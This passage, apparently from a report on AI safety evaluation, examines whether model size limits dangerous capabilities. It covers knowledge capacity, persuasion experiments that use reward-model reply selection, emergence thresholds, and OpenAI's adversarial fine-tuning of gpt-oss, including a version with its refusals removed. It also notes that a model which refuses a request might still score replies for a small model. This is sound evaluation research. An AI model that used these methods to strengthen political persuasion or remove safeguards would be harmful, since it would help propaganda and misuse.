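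Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated the amount of knowledge a model can store in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models on facts about invented people and calculated how many bits of information the models could give back. The maximum was about 2 bits per parameter. For a model the size of VibeThinker-3B, that comes to:

3 × 10^9 parameters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits ≈ 0.75 gigabytes

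Models reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures the figure was closer to 1 bit, which would halve the total. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), by John Morris and colleagues, gives a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 1.35 gigabytes for 3 billion parameters. But that estimate comes from models memorising random strings, and reproducing a string is easier than using a fact to answer a new question. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, and under either one a 3-billion-parameter model could not store everything that a model a hundred times larger could.

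This bound limits how much a model can know in total, but not which subjects it can learn. Choosing one value out of a million takes about 20 bits, so 6 billion bits could record some 300 million such choices, ignoring the space needed to store what each one is about. The specialist knowledge behind a dangerous task might take up a tiny fraction of that. A small model would rarely learn it from general web text, but a developer could make the chosen facts more frequent in the training data, as Gu and colleagues did with their biographies. An evaluator can reasonably infer from 3 billion parameters that a model has large gaps in its knowledge, but can't tell from that number which subjects are missing.

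The bound also doesn't apply to a system that includes a search tool. VibeThinker-3B has no training in calling tools, but a program around it could run the searches and put the results in the prompt for the model to reason about. Search won't fill every gap in knowledge, because a reader needs some background to know what to look for and to understand the results. GPQA's questions, for example, were designed to be hard to answer by searching, and skilled people outside the field mostly got them wrong even with unrestricted access to the web.

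## Political persuasion: an 8-billion-parameter model trained to match GPT-4o

VibeThinker-3B learned mostly from problems whose answers software could check. Software can't check political persuasion this way, because the only evidence of success is that people change their minds. Safety evaluators track persuasion because a persuasive model could spread propaganda cheaply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which models tried to shift people's views on nine controversial topics, and models with greater general capability did much better. If small models were always weak persuaders, evaluators could leave them out of such tests.

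Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, found that larger models tend to persuade better. They also got a model with 8 billion parameters to persuade about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they used a version of GPT-4o to do it.

### Measuring a change of opinion

The team ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Some people took part more than once, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average and covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The software also randomly assigned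 the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence.

Ratings can drift even if nobody tries to change them, so a control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation. The effect of a model is then

persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

with an adjustment for the initial ratings. An effect of 9 points means that people ended up 9 points closer to the model's position on average. It doesn't mean that 9% of them changed sides.

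### What a tenfold increase in compute adds

To separate scale from training method, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). When they included commercial models, the increase was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13).

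In the first experiment, none of the open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer moved opinion by more than 5.5 points, while the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 moved it by 8.7 and GPT-4o by 8.4. An evaluator could have taken 5.5 points as the ceiling for small models.

Among commercial models alone, the trend could not be distinguished from zero, at 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute (−1.18 to 1.85). Their developers had all used different post-training, which can matter more than scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. By comparison, the overall trend predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in compute.

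### Choosing the best of twelve replies

In the second experiment, the team tried two ways to make models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other was to choose their replies with a reward model, which the team trained on 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would shift. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

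The effects, in points, were as follows. The team couldn't fine-tune most of the commercial models and didn't try it on any of them:

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | – | 8.1 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | – | 8.4 | – |
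| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | – | 11.5 | – |

With the reward model, the smaller Llama rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points (95% interval 8.1 to 9.9), compared with 8.6 for GPT-4o (7.3 to 9.8). The intervals largely overlap, so the two appear about level.

The gain of 3.0 points is well above the 1.8 that a tenfold increase in compute adds. At that rate, getting the same gain from scale would take about 46 times as much compute, or 22 to 140 times given the uncertainty in the slope. The larger Llama took about 50 times as much compute to pretrain as the smaller one, but the smaller Llama with the reward model was more persuasive than the larger one without it.

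The larger Llama also improved with the reward model, though by less, and its lead over the smaller one shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8. The commercial models gained nothing on average in this experiment and 0.8 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, which left the reward model less to choose from. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so halving the spread halves the predicted gain.

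The small model matched a version of GPT-4o from the previous year, but newer large models were already two to three points ahead. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8 in the third experiment.

### Does the reward model count towards the system's size?

In a University of Oxford press release, Kobi Hackenburg said that very small models can match massive proprietary ones after fine-tuning. That is misleading if "fine-tuning" has its usual meaning. Fine-tuning alone raised the smaller Llama only to 6.7 points, and its average effect across both Llama models was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all the improvement came from the reward model, which did not change Llama's parameters.

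That reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so the system that matched GPT-4o included a model just as large. The research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 50 times that of the smaller Llama and well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The result is still informative about the small model, because Llama wrote every reply that participants read. It could already write replies good enough to match GPT-4o, but not reliably on the first attempt, so its original score of 5.9 points underestimated what better elicitation could get out of it. The result doesn't show whether an 8-billion-parameter model could do as well by itself, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not train a small reward model or train Llama to write the winning replies on the first attempt.

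VibeThinker-3B also depended on stronger models, but only during training, so anyone can now run it without them. The persuasion system needs its reward model at every turn of a conversation, and OpenAI could cut off access to a reward model that runs on its servers.

Hackenburg and colleagues worry that people with little computing power could use this method to get around the safeguards on proprietary models. This danger seems limited when GPT-4o does the scoring, because anyone who can use it for that could usually ask it to write the arguments too, and it would be about as persuasive alone as with Llama. Using both models would mainly help someone whose requests GPT-4o refuses, provided it would still score the replies. An open reward model would remove the dependence on GPT-4o, and even a large one might be dangerous.

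For a ceiling on persuasion, evaluators should count the helper towards the system's size if it has to run during the conversation. A larger model that only helped with training doesn't count, so the ceiling has to hold even for systems trained with such help. Counted this way, the experiment shows that an evaluator can't rule out a persuasive system just because the model writing the messages is small, but it doesn't disprove a ceiling on complete systems with 8 billion parameters.

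### Persuasion without accuracy

Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. This 2.3-point gain from changing the prompt was larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

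However, the number of claims explains little of the reward model's effect. For the Llama models, it added only about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points of the average 2.3-point gain. Most of the improvement probably came from other qualities of the replies the reward model chose.

A small model's limited store of facts does not necessarily rule out a strategy based on evidence. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate, which fits the evidence that factual knowledge depends on size, but the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points but had no clear effect on persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its predecessor,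 but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

False claims don't seem to explain why a model is persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Still, a claim can persuade someone without being true, so gaps in a small model's knowledge may make its arguments less accurate without making them much less effective. A poor score on factual recall is therefore weak evidence that a model can't persuade.

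### Current models against skilled humans

Newer models have since beaten expert human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared people with six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI models beat them by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

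The small Llama's 9.0 points with the reward model and the debaters' 8.3 come from different experiments, so the similar figures don't show that the two are equally persuasive. The 2026 study used only ten topics, and its control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody has yet tested a small model and expert debaters in the same trial.

Much of the AI models' advantage came from how much they could write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Small models can also write long messages quickly, so this advantage may not require a large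 model. But the study included no small models, and a weaker model's long messages might not be convincing.

### Whether the effects last or transfer

All these figures come from paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. A single message of about 200 words from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, while a conversation moved it by about 9, so about a third of the conversation's effect depends on people staying to talk.

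The effects also fade. In the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither follow-up included the small Llama with its reward model.

There is some evidence that persuasion transfers from opinions to actions. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. But the stakes were low, and when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect from either conversation.

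### Another test of the small model

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The researchers measured how the opinions of 835 people in the United States changed after reading short texts on ten political questions. Each person read either neutral texts or texts from one of four models. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the small model's average effect from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's own scale, which isn't comparable with the 100-point scale above. GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, had an average effect of 0.05, no better than the neutral texts.

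Taken at face value, this is stronger evidence against a size ceiling than the 2025 result, because the small model needed no help from a larger model while people read its texts. It also conflicts with the earlier finding that fine-tuning barely helped, though differences in training data and format may explain why.

GPT-4's result is a reason for caution. Dalmiere and colleagues told GPT-4 to be persuasive and gave it each reader's personal details, yet its texts had no measurable advantage over neutral text. In the much larger 2025 experiments, even a single message from GPT-4o clearly changed opinions. Something about the GPT-4 texts or the way the study measured opinion may have hidden an effect, which would make GPT-4 a poor benchmark for the small model. Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't register their analysis in advance. They didn't test a reward model, so the evidence for the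 method that brought the small Llama level with GPT-4o still comes from the 2025 experiments.

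## Locating the size at which a skill appears: repeated runs and fine-tuned weak models

Most of the size thresholds described so far rest on one or a few training runs at each size. A model that failed might have succeeded with a different random seed or more training on the task. Researchers have tested both possibilities by training many copies of a model that differ only in seed and by fine-tuning models that seem too weak for a task.

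### Eighty restarts of the same model

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how random seeds affect the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Pretraining dozens of copies would have cost too much, so they took the finished models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training all the parameters on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture.

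When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one still scoring near zero and the other scoring 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or better. All copies of the larger model reached that score with the 10% mixture.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a score near zero means the model isn't choosing an option at all. The two groups differ mainly in whether the model has relearned the answer format, which is a modest skill. The comparison between sizes is also uneven, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice.

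Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test on small networks trained from scratch. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest sizes, every run failed. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs did well while others still failed. As size increased further, both the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually. The most common result, however, jumped abruptly from failure to success, at a larger size than the one where runs first succeeded.

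Zhao and colleagues treat the smallest size at which successes appear as the minimum capacity for the task. Part of this limit looks firm, since one-layer networks added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never managed longer ones, however wide they were.

### How a gradual change looks like a threshold

Suppose that the chance of learning a task rises steadily with size, as in this invented example:

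| Parameters | Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that 5 runs all fail | Chance that 30 runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2% | 90% | 55% |
| 200 million | 10% | 59% | 4% |
| 400 million | 35% | 12% | almost 0 |
| 800 million | 70% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 1.6 billion | 95% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If a researcher trains one model of each size, the most likely outcome is that the three smallest fail and the two largest succeed. The plot then shows a sharp threshold between 400 and 800 million parameters, although nothing special happens there. In repeated runs, more than a third of the 400-million-parameter models would have learned the task.

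The same arithmetic gives the most that a series of failures can establish. If n independent runs all fail, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and 30 failures with a rate of up to about 9.5%. A researcher would need 299 failures in a row to bring the limit below 1%. Low success rates do occur. For example, the four-layer networks found eigenvalues in only 4 of 30 runs. Such rates matter for safety because someone who wants a dangerous model needs only one successful run and can then copy the result. At a success rate of 9.5%, ten attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

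The formula covers only runs that share a training recipe. A thousand failures with a badly chosen learning rate would reveal little about a better one, and small models are especially sensitive to such choices. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The share of combinations that gave a loss close to the best achievable was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Ten random tries would therefore miss every good combination 44% of the time for the smaller model, but only 4% for the larger one. Using the same number of tries at every size favours the larger model and can make a threshold look higher than it is. Lourie and colleagues measured average loss, so the effect on any particular skill could be larger or smaller.

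### What the successful runs learn

Resetting the last layers of a finished model is an imperfect substitute for training it again. The Pythia family of open models allows a more direct comparison because it includes ten complete pretraining runs at each of several sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to read a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last token, and supply the missing token. At the smaller sizes, only some runs learned to do this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs did, and larger models generally learned the task earlier.

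Within a run, the probability that the model gave to the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues recorded how strongly the later checkpoint's attention heads weighted each token in the prompt, then imposed those attention patterns on the earlier checkpoint. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the earlier network could already do its part of the task.

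This fits the account by Zucchet and colleagues, in which a network learns sparse attention suddenly after a long plateau. It may also explain why the chance of success rises with size. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, networks with more attention heads learned better, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, which would give a larger model more chances to find one. But their evidence from language models covers only elementary skills, and they mostly tested each skill with a single prompt. When they tried several prompts for the same skill, the jumps came at different times.

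If a known pattern has to form before a skill can appear, it can serve as a warning that the skill is coming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in seed. In every network, a head that attends to the previous token formed before the network learned to continue repeated sequences, typically 975 training steps before. Forecasts based on this head gave a 300-step window for when the skill would appear. They were right for all 15 networks held back for testing and for 19 of 20 networks trained in two new set-ups.

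The warning sign was less reliable in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. It appeared there in all ten neural networks that Howe had prevented from learning the skill. Also requiring an early improvement in behaviour removed these false alarms. Such forecasts depend on knowing which internal pattern a skill needs, which is far harder to establish for breaking into a computer network than for continuing a sequence.

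### Fine-tuning models that are too weak

Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast when a skill will appear without knowing how the model performs it internally. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a task let weaker checkpoints begin to do it, and the more examples they used, the weaker the checkpoint could be.

They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, where a lower loss means a stronger model. At a given loss, the three sizes performed similarly, both before and after fine-tuning. Scores followed a bent line:

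score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, and A sets how steeply scores rise once the skill has appeared. E is the point of emergence, the loss below which a model starts to beat guessing. Snell and colleagues then described how E changes with fine-tuning:

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The constants k and α set how quickly the threshold changes as D grows, and C is the threshold at a single example, since log(1) = 0. The researchers fit all the constants to the scores of fine-tuned models. They forecast the threshold for a model that receives only a prompt by setting D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

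With invented values of k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.7, and natural logarithms, the threshold is a loss of 1.71 for a prompt with five examples and 2.06 after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model with a loss of 2.0 would perform at chance when prompted but begin to succeed after fine-tuning. A researcher can fine-tune such models on different amounts of data and extrapolate the curve to the prompted threshold, without needing a model strong enough to cross it.

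Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks that the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints could not do, or could barely do, when prompted. They fitted the law to those checkpoints alone and compared its forecasts with the thresholds they found using the larger models. They also left out the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how far ahead the method worked:

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss (nats) | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
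|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.022 | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 0.064 | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 1.9 times ahead |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. A nat is a unit of loss, and a model whose loss falls by 0.1 nats gives the actual next token about 10% more probability on average.

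The forecasts were sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Without the two smallest fine-tuning sets, the error on CoLA rose to 0.63 nats. For CommonsenseQA, the researchers had drawn two random samples of examples at each data size. The error was 1.56 nats using only the first sample and 0.04 using only the second. The 90% interval for the first sample's forecast didn't include the true value, so a forecaster without larger models to check against would not have known the forecast was wrong.

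### How far training can lower a threshold

The method is mainly meant to predict what future models will do when prompted. A safety evaluator can also use the fitted curve in reverse, to estimate how weak a model can be and still begin to do the task after fine-tuning.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect in training compute. Among models released before November 2023, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. This lowered the threshold about 17-fold, and the threshold on GSM8K shifted similarly.

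Much of the MMLU shift probably came from learning to handle multiple-choice questions, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Newer models beat older ones of equal compute by about seven points on standard MMLU, but the lead disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to each written-out answer. The point of emergence is also only where scores start to exceed chance, which may be far below a useful level of skill.

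Fine-tuning moved the threshold and removed much of the apparent jump, but larger training runs still produced better models. After every model had been fine-tuned on the same 64,000 questions, a simple trend in pretraining compute accounted for 95% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 63% before.

Snell and colleagues found that the MMLU threshold depended heavily on the type of elicitation. Changing the number of solved examples in the prompt hardly moved it, and neither did training a short prefix to place before the prompt while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. But fine-tuning restricted to the simplest kind of change to each of the model's tables of parameters moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. A tester who relies on prompts could therefore miss a skill that even limited fine-tuning would bring out.

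However, the emergence law can't supply a minimum size. The term k·log(D)^α, which moves the threshold towards weaker models, grows without limit as D increases. Taken literally, the formula implies that any model could do the task with enough examples. A model with a few hundred parameters will never pass a law exam, so the curve must fail somewhere beyond the measured range, but the fit doesn't show where.

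### Does the scoring create the jump?

All of this assumes that there is a real threshold to locate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer counts only if every token is correct, and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

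accuracy ≈ p^(number of tokens in the answer)

Steady improvement can look sudden when an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 70% to 90% over three model sizes, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. Small tests had also contributed to the apparent jumps, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the listed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing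 scoring methods. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to models that always choose their most likely token, and derives the jumps from a smooth trend in individual tokens.

But some jumps remain under gradual scores. Snell and colleagues still saw a jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability of the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a score that Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended, the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. MMLU performance still improved sharply between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model formed separate groups even when measured by their loss on MMLU questions, although their losses on the training data formed a single group. Changing the score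 can't remove those groups, because some copies had learned the format and others hadn't.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes many jumps partly to scoring and others to real transitions in what a network has learned, which fits this evidence. A model that scores zero may therefore be getting most of each answer right, or it may have failed to learn a skill that it would have learned from another random seed.

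Safety evaluators still need pass/fail scores, because a computer exploit that is 95% correct usually doesn't work. But gradual scores help them judge how close a failing model is to succeeding. If a task takes 100 correct tokens in a row, a model with 95% accuracy per token succeeds 0.6% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy succeeds 37% of the time.

### Forecasts for harder tasks

Snell and colleagues also tried their method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them when prompted. After fitting the law to fine-tuned LLaMA 2 models, they predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second method of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion. They couldn't check the forecast because there was no larger LLaMA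 2 model. The predicted threshold was only about 0.15 nats of loss beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. At that scale, a forecast that missed by 0.1 nats, which they would count as a success, could be off by a factor of two or three in model size.

That forecast also doesn't set a ceiling on programming ability, because it applies only to prompted models trained on LLaMA 2's data. The 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker, trained differently, later solved about half the problems on another programming test. Changing the pretraining data alone can move the threshold. When Snell and colleagues compared two generations of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their data, the second began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss on the same reference text. The emergence law correctly predicted which generation would succeed first.

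Later work on forecasting has produced mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that performance on individual tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

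Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, used a model with at most 1 billion parameters to predict how larger models would score on reasoning tests. They measured how much probability the small model assigned to worked solutions from a frontier model, giving more weight to the parts that mattered most for the task. This predicted the scores of models with up to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks more accurately than earlier methods. The method needs a stronger model that can already write good solutions, so it can't forecast a skill that no model yet has.

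The emergence law, by contrast, requires some of the fine-tuned models to succeed. If they all stay at chance, the curve has no bend to fit. Good training examples may also be scarce for a dangerous task. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. They also note that the law may not apply to distilled models, whose abilities could differ from those of other models with the same pretraining loss.

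## Testing the worst case before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss models

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models to forecast what stronger ones would do. A developer about to publish a model's parameters can use fine-tuning more directly, by training the model to be as dangerous as possible and measuring what it can then do. OpenAI did this before it released two open models in August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters (5.1 billion active), and gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion (3.6 billion active). Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the tests had to cover what it might do after others modified it.

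### The adversary OpenAI assumed

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. They assumed this adversary could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone able to build one would have little need for gpt-oss.

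The OpenAI team then trained gpt-oss-120b as an adversary might, using the company's own reinforcement learning software to make one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. The biology version learned to use a web browser and got extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, the task on which it had trailed experts most in early tests. The cybersecurity version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player exploits a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The team also tested a version that no longer refused dangerous requests, so that they wouldn't mistake refusal for inability.

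On one test, a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%.

The assumption that the adversary couldn't pretrain a similar model is weaker than it looks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and gpt-oss-20b took just over a tenth as many. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the chips would cost about $4.2 million for the larger model and less than $500,000 for the smaller one. An adversary who could afford that would still lack the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

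### Results against o3, rival models and experts

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned biology model with o3, its own leading reasoning model from earlier in 2025, and with three open models from Chinese developers:

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 | Against rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | about 20% | above | below | within the margin of error |
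| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median) | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below | clearly above |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

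Fine-tuning helped less in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models in five emulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses more than a lack of security knowledge. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands and abandoned promising approaches too early.

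A real attacker can keep trying, so the team also estimated how much repeated attempts would help. They fitted this formula to their results:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent the attempts are. When α = 1, they are fully independent. A smaller α means that a model that has failed once will probably fail again. If p were 20%, for example, twelve independent attempts would solve 93% of the challenges. With α = 0.3, twelve attempts would solve only 38%, and 367 attempts would solve 73%. From the real scores, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code in private may be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably get the attacker detected.

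### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The conclusion relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the fine-tuned model is no better, it should be below High too.

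This argument left little margin in biology. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method for OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement. It described o3 as close to the High threshold because o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. The case that gpt-oss-120b was below High therefore depended largely on the model's weakness at finding errors in protocols.

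METR asked for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. The fine-tuned model trailed o3 on most tests, but outsiders can't check how far either model was from those thresholds. METR was otherwise fairly satisfied and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models as a group more dangerous. It concluded that the added danger would be small, because another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. Two of the three open models used for comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out while the tests were under way. When SecureBio did its assessment, the main model for comparison was DeepSeek R1, which generally did worse than the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

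OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, and it gave them no browser in its own main biology tests, so they could probably be made more dangerous than their scores suggest. The comparison is therefore cautious, because it favored gpt-oss and still put it only slightly ahead. But it can't show that a release is safe in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High capability.

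### What OpenAI inferred without testing

OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b. For gpt-oss-20b it relied on an inference: if the more capable model stays below High after fine-tuning, the less capable one should too. The two models' ordinary scores, as percentages, support this better for some skills than for others:

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | 91.7 | 92.5 |
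| AIME 2025, with tools | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 60.7 | 62.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, without tools | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult medical conversations) | 10.8 | 30.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.7 | 16.8 |

The larger model does much better on tasks that depend on stored knowledge, as the evidence on factual recall would predict, so the inference is fairly strong for biology. The two models are nearly level on mathematics and software, and a modest difference in how well they respond to fine-tuning could reverse their order. The inference is probably right, but OpenAI could have tested it directly for less than it spent testing the larger model.

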